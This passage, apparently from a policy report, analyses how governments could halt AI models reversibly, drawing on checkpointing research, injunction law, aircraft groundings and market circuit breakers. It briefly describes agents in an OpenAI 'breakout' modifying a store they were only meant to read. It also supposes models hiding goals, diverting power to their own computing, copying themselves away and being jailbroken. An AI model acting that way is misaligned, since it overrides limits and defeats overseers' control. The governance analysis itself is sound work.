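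Some test results also make no difference to the decision. An official who knows only the probability should delete the model only if that probability is above 20 percent. If a week of tests can only move it from 10 percent to either 5 or 15 percent, the official will let the model run in both cases. The tests have produced real information, but the suspension has caused a loss of 5 without changing what the official does.

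How much investigators can learn during a pause depends on the question. Tracing an intrusion, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, mostly means reading logs and may take only days. Finding out whether a model would pursue a hidden goal in situations it hasn't yet encountered is a research problem, and a week's pause may not help.

A suspension can even prevent people from gathering evidence. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguish cases in which research can proceed without the project from cases in which only the project produces the information. Biologists can study wild plants without clearing the land, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies the extreme case, in which the decision maker learns only by making an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann accept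 that the case for some development is stronger when learning depends on going ahead, but they add that a small amount, such as a few exploratory wells, may be enough.

For an AI model, the equivalent of an exploratory well is running it on an isolated cluster, where investigators can watch it without exposing anyone else. An order to switch the model off completely would be worse if the missing evidence was about how it behaves. Isolation won't answer every question, because a model may behave differently with real customers and real tools.

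There are many steps between a full stop and normal operation, such as halving a model's computing power or disabling one capability. The simplest proofs about option value consider only all-or-nothing choices, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose any level in between. The numbers for a full suspension therefore may not apply to a partial one. A partial measure may cause less disruption and let officials keep gathering evidence, but it also leaves part of the danger in place.

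Delay can help even if it reveals nothing new about the danger. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay can also be useful if the action itself will be better later. The June controls on Anthropic's models, for example, gave engineers time for a repair, and officials could have judged in advance whether a repair was likely.

According to the same post, delay often reduces the benefits of acting and can mean missing a window altogether. In the example, each further week of suspension subtracts another 5, so sixteen weeks would use up the whole option value of 80. An official who thinks each week that the answer is a few days away could extend the suspension well past that point, since each extension looks minor on its own. To renew an order, the official should have to show what investigators learned or repaired during the last one and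 what they expect from the next.

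## Which actions against an AI system can be undone?

The case for a fast suspension assumed that engineers could restart the model and carry on as before. Most of the measures an official might want are harder to classify than a suspension or a deletion, partly because "reversible" has four senses:

- A measure is technically reversible if the system can run again as it did before.
- It is legally reversible if a later order, ruling or vote can end it.
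- It is economically reversible if money or extra time can make good what people lost.
- It is informationally reversible if a court or agency can take back whatever people learned or copied because of it.

A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, and the department issued a second one. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The government could end the suspension, but that didn't bring back the rigs or the companies.

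Deleting a model and handing over a copy can both be hard to undo, for different reasons. If a developer deletes its only copy, it can't run the model again, but nobody has gained a secret. Giving a copy to a ministry leaves the developer with a working model, but the ministry then has one as well.

The table rates twelve measures in each sense. It assumes that the developer controls every copy of the model at the start.

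| Measure | Technical | Legal | Economic | Informational | What the ratings depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training at a checkpoint | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Engineers save the full training state, and machines are available later |
| Throttle inference | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Urgent users still get answers in time |
| Withdraw public access | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Customers have a substitute |
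| Disable one capability | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | The developer uses a filter or keeps the earlier weights |
| Isolate a cluster | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Few unrelated customers share the machines |
| Freeze weights in place (no deleting, altering or moving them) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | The developer can still run the model |
| Copy weights to the government | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | The holder can run the copy |
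| Compel disclosure of methods | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | How many people read them |
| Delete weights | No | In name only | Partly | Yes | No other copy survives |
| Transfer chips | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | The chips come back, and nobody wipes checkpoints stored with them |
| Transfer staff | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | People choose to return |
| Take ownership | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | The new owner keeps the company in working order |

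The measures differ little in the legal column. A later government can return a nationalized company, so a law that required only that officials be able to rescind an order would let them nationalize one overnight. Deletion fails in the technical column, but copying, compelled disclosure and a takeover do not, because all three can leave the system running well. They fail only in the informational column. No measure fully passes in the economic column, which is why the definition of a reversible measure allows for tolerable losses.

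Some ratings depend on how the developer carries out the order. For example, a developer can disable a capability by putting a filter in front of the model or by retraining the model until it loses the skill. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, was Claude Mythos 5 with classifiers in front of it, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Engineers can undo this kind of restriction at once by switching the classifiers off. Retraining changes the model's weights, so the developer can restore the skill only if it kept the old weights.

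Moving chips to a government project is also easier to undo than moving staff there, although an official might order both at once. A returned chip works as before. Researchers can go back to their old employer, but they can't take back what they taught their temporary colleagues. Similarly, the government can return a company's shares after a takeover, but the government's managers will already have had access to the weights, the training methods and the customers' data.

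### What it takes to resume a paused run

Developers already have a lot of practice at stopping and restarting training. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about nine times a day. Training of an earlier Meta model on 992 GPUs was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks.

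Engineers need more than the weights to resume a run. *Goku* (2025), a paper on a family of video-generating models, lists what else its developers save, including optimizer states and random states. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and it uses a record of recent adjustments to choose the next one. The random states determine things like the order in which the run shuffles its data. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that engineers also need to know how far through the data the run had got. Without that, the run may repeat some data and skip the rest.

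On a large cluster, these pieces sit on many different machines. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that a checkpoint has to combine them consistently, so engineers can't assemble one from parts saved at different moments. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights and telemetry would therefore save a model but not everything needed to resume its training run.

Saving a checkpoint is quick. *Goku* reports that saving one interrupted training for less than four seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on thousands of GPUs. Frontier models are much larger and may take longer to save, but an order to pause could normally allow time for one last checkpoint. Cutting the power instead would destroy the run's progress since its previous checkpoint.

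To resume a suspended run, the developer also needs machines. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* points out that saved progress is useful only if engineers can restore it on the hardware they have afterwards. Some systems make this easier by re-splitting a checkpoint to fit a different number of processors. That doesn't help a developer whose rented cluster has been let to someone else by the time the suspension ends, so an order may also have to bind the cloud company to keep the run resumable. Holding the machines idle is expensive. *TrainMover* (2024) puts the price of 16,000 GPUs at $1.44 million a day at Amazon's public rates.

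The restart takes minutes. *TrainMover* reports that for jobs on 8,192 GPUs, the checkpoint stage averaged 1.56 minutes and made up 35 percent of the total, so the whole restart took about four and a half minutes. Restarts are a little more disruptive in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) reports restarts of more than 300 seconds, and an ordinary restart also discards the attempts in progress. These losses are trivial compared with a week's suspension.

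All these figures describe recovery from breakdowns, usually with the same team and software still in place. A run suspended for three months might have to resume on different chips, with updated software and without some of its engineers. The evidence is therefore good for short pauses but much weaker for long ones.

Even a short pause in training may leave the finished model slightly different from what it would have been. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes pairs of training runs that started from the same base model and random seed. In short tests, their losses (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) matched for two steps and differed from the third, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. Some software aims for identical results, but *CRIUgpu* (2025) notes that this requires the same hardware and software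 both times.

Pausing a training run may change exactly which model it produces, but this hardly matters. The resumed run should produce a very similar model, and the developer could not have known exactly which one an uninterrupted run would produce.

It matters much more for a deleted model. If a court ordered the government to pay for retraining, the developer would get only a close relative of the lost model. As the title of the jailbreak paper indicates, such relatives can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so safety tests on the original would not show whether the replacement was safe. Retraining also requires good records. The researchers started from published checkpoints that came without training settings, and they had to recover the settings from the original developer's scripts.

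### Copying weights is not just preservation

An official investigating a dangerous model has good reasons to want a copy. The developer might delete evidence or quietly alter the model before anyone could test it, and government staff could study a copy on their own machines. Taking a copy seems like a form of preservation, so a legislature might well put it on the same list as saving a checkpoint.

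Copying the weights to an agency, even to protect evidence, would let the agency run the model without the developer's cooperation. The agency could then train away the safeguards or pass the model to other parts of the government. If the model was good at finding software flaws, the agency would also have acquired a hacking tool.

A court could later order the agency to destroy its copy, but nobody could verify that the agency had obeyed, for the same reason that nobody can verify that a developer has obeyed a deletion order. Destroying the copy also wouldn't erase information the agency had already obtained from the model, such as a list of unpatched flaws in another country's power grid.

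*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* names reversibility as one aim in designing a halt, and warns that once malicious actors or the public have a model's weights, it becomes very hard to stop the weights from being used. Most of this difficulty arises because a copy works without the developer, which is also true of a copy held by a government agency. The warning doesn't apply directly to an agency, which is not a malicious actor and usually answers to courts and a legislature. But a second copy also gives thieves a second target, perhaps one less secure than the developer's.

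The handover still belongs in the second tier because it can't be undone, even though governments already hold seized documents and other companies' secrets and punish officials who misuse them. Those safeguards make misuse less likely, and they might persuade a legislature to approve copying in a particular case.

A more serious objection is that the developer may itself be the suspect. If it holds the only copy of the weights, it can destroy the evidence even if the order forbids it. Officials who freeze the weights in place can get some protection by recording a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. Checking the hash later would expose a substituted model. It wouldn't prevent the developer from destroying the weights, but the law could punish both acts heavily.

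As a further safeguard, an outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy of the model while a court kept the key. The custodian couldn't run the model without the key. Releasing the key would be the irreversible step, and it could wait for a hearing. This works only if the developer encrypts the file before handing it over and the court keeps the key secure.

A model could also be built to run only on particular hardware, which would make a stray copy much less useful. In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* put such models in its lowest category of readiness, for technologies without working prototypes, so a legislature can't rely on this approach yet.

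Forcing a developer to disclose its training methods raises the same problem. A valuable method may fit on one page, and a court cannot make an official forget it. The harm depends on how widely the information spreads. One inspector who reads a document at the developer's office, and is not allowed to take notes, can do less damage than ten agencies that each receive the file. Neither disclosure can be undone, but a legislature might reasonably allow the first with less deliberation than the second.

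### What each halt leaves running

An order can be easy to reverse and still stop less than the official intended. The model in an AI agent only produces output. If someone asks it to send an email, it produces a request, and a separate program with access to the mail account sends the email. The model and that program often run on different companies' machines.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an agent to order supplies. The model runs on its developer's servers and the agent's program runs on a cloud company's. An official could act at any of the six sites that Perez identifies, with different results:

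1. Stop the model from producing output. The program may still carry out instructions it has already received.
2. Cut the program's connections to outside tools. It may try again, use a different tool, or send the order through another channel.
3. Shut down the server running the program. Someone can start the program elsewhere, and the model stays available to its other customers.
4. Shut down the servers running the model. The program keeps going, with some purchases already under way, while every other customer on those servers loses the model.
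5. Withhold the processors. Export controls can limit who acquires chips, but they don't govern what an owner does with the chips it already has.
6. Cut the power. The machines in that building stop, but the sudden loss may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

None of these steps recalls a message the agent has sent, reverses a payment, or corrects a record it has changed. If the agent ordered the wrong drug and the supplier has shipped it, the hospitals have to deal with the supplier.

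Perez notes that the July breakout at OpenAI revealed another site, a shared store of software components through which the agents communicated. They were supposed to read the store but not modify it. Officials working through the six sites could have missed it.

An effective stop may therefore require orders to several companies at once. Perez found no law that provides for this, and neither of the two American shutdown bills he examined specifies the sequence of steps. Cutting the power should usually come last, because it can destroy evidence and unsaved work that the other steps leave intact. A combined halt is only as reversible as its least reversible step. Saving the model and the program doesn't help much if the power cut has erased the only record of what the agent was doing.

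Any effects that remain after a halt come from what the agent did before anyone intervened, not from a fault in the halt. They are a reason to act early and to limit what agents can do before anyone has time to react. Perez proposes that, for certain actions, the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. For instance, a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file could stay recoverable for a time. This would restrain AI agents in much the same way that the two-tier rule restrains officials. It would also slow useful work, so he would require the delay only for actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

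### A stopped system can still be dangerous

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes the disaster that followed, when the train ran away and derailed.

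The engineer set the hand brakes on five locomotives and two other cars. Without the air brakes, the train would have needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly 26. He tested the hand brakes while the locomotives' air brakes were still on, so the test wrongly suggested that the hand brakes could hold the train alone. He then left the lead locomotive running, and its compressor kept the air brakes supplied.

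Later that night, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions required. The railway sent an employee with no background in operating locomotives to meet them. With the engine off, the compressor stopped and air began to leak from the brakes. The cars also had automatic brakes that respond to a fall in pressure, but the air leaked too slowly to trigger them. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed near the centre of the town at up to 65 miles per hour, and the explosions and fire killed 47 people.

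The engine was holding the parked train in place. Switching it off would have seemed an obvious step because it was on fire, and switching off an engine is reversible in a narrow technical sense. The shutdown was only one cause of the accident; the Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including a poor earlier repair and weak supervision. If the engineer had set enough hand brakes, the firefighters could have switched the engine off safely.

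Regulators responded partly with rules for leaving trains unattended. Perez reports that Transport Canada ordered railways to secure the cabs of unattended locomotives and remove their reversers (the handles that set the direction of travel). It also barred railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. Chemical plants have a similar problem, because an abrupt stop can set off the runaway reaction that operators were trying to prevent, so operators shut them down in a planned sequence.

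Before stopping an AI system, an official needs to know what depends on it. Perez imagines an agent that controls energy allocation and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to come to a halt "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that term. For this agent, a safe state would have to include human operators ready to take over the power supply.

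Hospitals and utilities can suffer irreversible harm from losing access to a model that was working properly. If a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, an order that withdraws access at 3 a.m. leaves the night staff to do it themselves. The developer can restore access in seconds once the order ends, but a patient may already have died waiting. The same order would do little harm if the hospital used the model only to draft newsletters. Whether withdrawing access can be undone therefore depends partly on how customers use the model, and the official who issues the order and the developer may both know little about that.

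Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops, such as triaging patients, authorizing payments or supplying water. He finds no existing law that requires this. Such a duty would make fast orders safer, because an official could withdraw a model without first finding out who depended on it. It would also be expensive, since hospitals would have to keep training staff in methods they rarely used.

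Until such a duty exists, an order could let essential services keep their access while everyone else loses it. That works fairly well if the worry is misuse by the public. But if the model itself is behaving dangerously, the exemption leaves it running where it could do the most harm. Moving those services to an earlier version is better, if that version doesn't have the same fault.

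## What do temporary court orders and safety groundings show?

American judges already issue orders much like those in the first tier. A judge who can't yet tell which side is right may order one of them to stop what it is doing for a few days, sometimes before that side has heard of the case. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), sets out the procedure.

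Rule 65 doesn't make anything illegal. The government would still need a law that the developer was breaking or about to break. Suppose Congress had banned developers from connecting a model to the internet after it failed certain tests, and officials learned that a company planned to do so tonight. They could ask for a temporary restraining order:

1. The government files sworn evidence. To proceed without notifying the company, it must give specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the company can be heard. Its lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court shouldn't require it.
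2. The judge issues an order that records the date and hour, the injury, why it is irreparable, and why the company had no notice.
3. A private applicant would have to post security, which is money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. The United States is exempt.
4. The order expires when the judge says, at most 14 days later. The judge can extend it for a similar period for a good reason, which goes on the record. A longer extension needs the company's consent.
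5. The court hears both sides as soon as possible on whether to grant a preliminary injunction. If the government doesn't pursue the case at that hearing, the judge must dissolve the order. The company can ask for this sooner, on two days' notice or less.

A preliminary injunction always requires notice, but it can last until the final judgment, which may take years. The 14-day limit therefore applies only to restraining a company without hearing from it, and the halt itself may last much longer. A company can also seek an injunction against the government, and Anthropic has won one.

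The government's exemption from posting security matters for AI because a developer that the government wrongly stopped would have no bond to claim against. Bray (2026) writes in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that even private applicants often avoid the requirement in practice. He also describes the opposite arrangement, in which the party facing an order posts a bond to avoid it. That could work if a faulty model threatened a customer with financial losses, but no bond would compensate people the model killed.

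Courts have issued temporary restraining orders against software. Perez cites one that the US government obtained in 2011 against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers.

### Saying exactly what must stop

Every order under Rule 65 must describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. A judge halting a training run would have to identify the run, the cluster, and what engineers must save before they stop, and couldn't just order the developer to "make the model safe".

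A company can obey a precisely worded order and still defeat its purpose. Perez recounts that when a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases. The court held Apple in contempt, and the Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that doesn't address what the company did. Governments can exploit precise wording too. An appeals court ruled that the Interior Department's second drilling moratorium was not contempt of court because the injunction covered only the first. An order to suspend a named training run would need to cover a restart under another name.

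An order also binds only the parties, the people who work for them, and others who knowingly act in concert with them. It might not cover a cloud company that merely hosts the model, so the government should name the company as a party.

### Weighing two possible mistakes

A judge who acts on incomplete evidence can wrongly grant an order or wrongly refuse one. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced the choice to a formula. The case concerned a small manufacturer of surgical staplers that had cut off its distributor. A judge should grant the distributor's request only if:

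P × H(refuse) > (1 − P) × H(grant)

P is the probability that the applicant will win at trial. H(refuse) is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H(grant) is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants it. Harm is irreparable if the court can't make up for it after the trial. The judge can include harm to third parties in either H term.

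Suppose the government asks a court to pause a training run on 16,000 GPUs for 14 days. At Amazon's public rate of $1.44 million a day, a wrong order would cost about $20 million. Suppose also that, if the government is right, the run will do $1 billion of damage in those 14 days unless someone stops it. If the government has a 10 percent chance of being right, the expected harm is $100 million from refusing the order and $18 million from granting it, so the judge should grant it. At 1 percent, the figures are $10 million and $19.8 million, so the judge should refuse. The break-even point is just under 2 percent.

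The government needs a stronger case if the danger is less immediate. If a dangerous run had only a 1% chance of doing its damage within the 14 days, H(refuse) would fall to $10 million, and the government would have to be more than two-thirds likely to be right. This may be more realistic for a model still in training that has no access to the outside world.

The formula also compares an order only with doing nothing, so it can support deleting a model even when a pause would prevent the same damage at a much smaller loss. Bray adds a factor the formula omits, which is how much the court can expect to learn. A judge can grant an order for a day or a week, review the evidence, and revise the order. Bray wants judges to design orders that help them learn more, rather than try to prevent every interim harm.

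Brooks (2023) rejects the formula altogether. He argues that it multiplies the chance that a party is legally right by a harm that may be legally irrelevant. He compares this to a doctor testing for obesity by multiplying a patient's waist size by his body mass index. In one case he discusses, a court temporarily blocked a casino on tribal land after weighing lost income against crime and another tribe's loss of regulatory authority, although the final judgment would have depended on regulations and a treaty.

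This objection is weaker if a statute allows an order only when a model is dangerous. The government's chance of winning is then close to the chance of harm, and Brooks accepts multiplying a harm by its probability. But a statute might require only a "credible risk". The government could then be 90 percent likely to win its case against a model that has only a 10 percent chance of doing damage even if the risk is credible. A judge who multiplied 0.9 by the full $1 billion would overstate the expected harm of refusing by a factor of ten.

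Brooks would have judges decide the legal question as best they can while favoring the choice that leaves them more room to change course. He imagines a judge who would allow an execution today by a narrow margin but sees a 40 percent chance that more evidence will change her mind. She should postpone it. His argument supports the two-tier rule without requiring anyone to put a value on the harms.

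### Why the usual test may be too strict

The Supreme Court's test is harder to satisfy than the formula. According to *A Mild Winter* (2013), the Court first endorsed four factors in a 2008 case about naval sonar. As Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, set them out, an applicant must show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
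- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order is in the public interest.

Roberts held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough to justify an order. A government with a 10 percent chance of being right about a catastrophe would lose, even though the formula strongly supports an order. Tying orders to observable events would make it easier for the government to show that it was likely to win its case, but it would still have to show that irreparable harm was likely. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, would have accepted a less certain harm where the legal case was strong. Congress would need to put a similar rule in an AI statute if it wanted courts to stop unlikely catastrophes.

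The sonar case also shows that a brief stop can be more disruptive than it looks. Environmental groups had won an injunction requiring the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards the Navy had accepted. This enlarged the shutdown area more than a hundredfold. The sonar could be switched on again, but training scenarios took days to develop, so each extra shutdown could waste several days of work. The Court lifted the restriction, partly in deference to senior officers' predictions about the effect on training. Judges reviewing an AI order might defer to security officials too, which would make court review a weaker check than it appears.

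### The status quo of a training run

Judges often say that a temporary order should preserve the status quo. If one side wants to demolish a house, that clearly means leaving it standing. The phrase is ambiguous for a training run, which changes the model continuously. Preserving the activity means letting the run continue, while preserving the model in its current state means stopping it. Some courts instead define the status quo as the last state of affairs before the dispute began, which would usually let a run continue if it started before anyone objected. The government and the developer could each choose the definition that suited them.

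Legal scholars, including Thomas Lee in a 2001 article on preliminary injunctions, have criticized the concept for years. Bray more usefully asks which final remedy the court might lose if it does nothing. For instance, a court that lets a company publish a rival's trade secret can't later order the company to keep it secret.

If the developer has saved a checkpoint, the court can later order a return to that version of the model. The court loses this option if someone releases or steals the new weights, or if the model copies itself elsewhere. An order that forbids release and isolates the cluster may therefore be enough to preserve the option while training continues. Officials would need a full pause if they couldn't trust the isolation, or if the model needed outside tools for its training.

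Courts have traditionally been more cautious about orders that command an action than about orders that forbid one. The injunction in the stapler case barred the manufacturer from violating the contract and also required it to tell dealers that the distributor was still authorized. For AI, this distinction is a poor guide to what can be undone. A command could require the developer to save a checkpoint, which protects it, or to give the ministry a copy of the weights, which has permanent effects. Under a ban on making backups, the developer could lose its model if a disk failed. The wording is also easy to manipulate, because "do not continue the run" and "shut down the run" require the same thing.

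### Could free-speech law set a time limit?

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval before showing a film. The Court still allowed advance review under certain conditions. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment, and must either approve the film or go to court within a short, specified period. Until the court rules, any restraint may only preserve the status quo, and the court must decide promptly.

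These safeguards would apply to an order against a model only if the order restrained protected speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and what people write with a model, but not the model's weights. They treat limits on releasing a model or offering it through an API as an administrative prior restraint, meaning advance control through a licensing procedure, and expect courts to allow these limits. They expect much more resistance to secrecy orders for AI research. To defend such an order, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

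On this reasoning, a developer would have a weak free-speech argument against a pause in training, because the order would stop a computation before there was a model to release. It would have a better argument against an order withdrawing a chatbot that millions of people use for writing. The AI Kill Switch Act could be vulnerable to that second argument, since it makes the company, rather than the official, go to court and sets no end date for the order. Congress could require the official to go to court within days even where the Constitution doesn't. This would be a small burden for an official with good evidence.

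### Orders that need no judge

Agencies differ greatly in what they can do alone. Perez notes that a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the Labor Secretary ask a court for an order. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, can ground an entire type of aircraft immediately.

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act is a compromise between these, because it lets an agency act first but makes it go to court to keep its order in force. The Environmental Protection Agency normally sues to stop pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger. If a lawsuit can't provide protection quickly enough, the agency may issue its own order, which lasts up to 60 days. If the agency sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

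Sixty days is still a long time to pause a training run. At $1.44 million a day, idling the processors in the earlier example would cost $86 million before any judge had to look at the evidence. A legislature would also have to stop officials from issuing a new order on the same facts each time the old one expired. Securities regulators used to renew trading suspensions this way.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date. The FAA barred American operators from flying the aircraft on 13 March 2019, within days of the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Nobody had yet established the cause. Perez explains that the fault lay in how the flight-control software interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so the repair required new software, new training and a fresh review.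 The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still had to undergo the specified repairs before it flew again. The FAA had handled battery failures on the Boeing 787 in much the same way in 2013. Neither aircraft's return to service depended on finishing the accident investigation.

| Order | What ends it | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order without notice | A date at most 14 days away, unless the judge extends it | A judge sees the evidence first, and inaction ends the order | The danger may last longer than the order |
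| Preliminary injunction | Final judgment, or an earlier change by the judge | Both sides are heard, and the judge can adjust the terms | It can last for years |
| Section 303 order | 60 days, unless the agency sues | The agency can act without a judge | The target may wait two months for a hearing |
| 737 MAX grounding | Proof of repair | The danger can't return by default | It has no limit if nobody can prove safety |

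An order that expires on a fixed date protects the developer from an official who forgets about the case or would rather not decide it. But if the order will lapse in two weeks, the developer has little reason to fix a fault that takes three months to repair. If the order instead lasts until the developer shows that the danger has ended, the developer has a strong reason to make the repair, but the official no longer has to show that the danger continues.

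The FAA could require proof of safety before lifting a grounding because it had an identifiable fault and an established way to certify aircraft. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models ended in a similar way, since the company could test whether its new filter blocked the demonstrated bypass. If officials suspected that a model was concealing a harmful goal, nobody could say which test result would settle the question, so an order that lasted until the developer proved the model safe could last forever.

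A statute could combine the two designs. An emergency order would expire after 14 days unless a court extended it, and the developer could end it sooner by proving that it had made the repair. To get an extension, the official would have to say what proof of repair would be enough to end the order. An official who couldn't say would in effect be asking for a permanent ban, which the two-tier rule leaves to the second tier.

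## What do trading halts and bank holidays show?

American stock exchanges have a market-wide circuit breaker that halts trading in all shares without an order from any official. It is triggered when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls a set percentage below its previous close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day.

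The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and a brokers' self-regulator with advice from trading firms, explains how the halts work. Software calculates the three levels each morning and checks the index every second from 9:30 a.m. If the index crosses a level, the software sends a message, and the exchanges halt more than 9,000 securities. Nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified or can delay the halt as a favor. The exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deliberated earlier, when they wrote and approved the rule.

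In 2020, staff at CME, where futures on the index trade, still halted trading by hand. They waited for word on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute after each breach. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

The thresholds for halting trading have been revised repeatedly. The exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day, and set them at falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, a fall of a given number of points became smaller in percentage terms. In October 1997 a drop of only 4.54 percent halted trading, although the exchanges had raised the thresholds that January. They then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10 percent, which was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered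 within minutes. The present levels date from 2012. A threshold in an AI statute could become outdated in the same way. As chips got cheaper, increasingly powerful models would fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold for computing costs unless officials kept revising it.

### March 2020 and January 2016

The current American circuit breakers first halted trading in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19. They halted it four times in eight trading days, always at the 7 percent level.

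| Date | Halt began | Index at its lowest | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but its decline never reached 13 percent. All the shares in it were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices soon became less erratic. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were largely judging their own rule, though, and nobody knows how prices would have behaved without it.

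China's experience was much worse. Its regulator introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the market hit the first threshold, reopened, and took seven minutes to hit the second. On 7 January it hit both again, and according to DW it took one minute to hit the second after reopening. The session lasted half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that day, its fourth in operation.

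### Does a coming halt speed up selling?

An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares can't sell them while the market is closed, whatever news arrives, and she may end up unable to repay the loan. If she thinks a halt is near, she has a reason to sell now. Many investors are in her position, so the price has to drop until people who are more pessimistic about the shares are willing to buy. The drop brings the halt nearer and gives everyone else a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

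The 2017 draft derives this result from a model of a market with two groups of investors who disagree about how fast dividends will grow. Without a breaker, the share price reflects both groups' beliefs in proportion to their wealth. When a breaker closes the market, the optimists can't risk carrying debt, so the price reflects only the pessimists' beliefs, even if the pessimists own very little. The draft deliberately assumes a market that works perfectly, so its model can show the harm a breaker does but leaves out the panic and missing information that a breaker is supposed to remedy.

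Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) also tested the model in the published version. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market moved closer to the threshold, trading grew heavier, further falls became more likely, and prices swung more, with the swings growing faster close to the threshold. Some of this would happen in any steep fall, but the model predicts the faster growth in price swings near the threshold.

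Other researchers disagree. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, studied the four halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back just before them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening, but also attracted buyers for the shares that had fallen most. March 2020 is a weak test of the magnet effect because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for the effect to develop during normal trading.

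The evidence against badly spaced thresholds is better. When trading resumes after a short halt and a longer one looks likely, investors have a strong reason to sell before it starts. In China, the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. SEC staff had noticed the same problem in 1997, when trading resumed after the first halt and prices fell straight to a second threshold that ended the session.

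A developer could behave the same way. If officials throttle its model today and the published rules provide for a shutdown tomorrow, the developer might spend the night copying the model's weights to a cluster abroad. An early measure in such a series should therefore ban moving the weights, even if it restricts little else.

### What an AI trigger could measure

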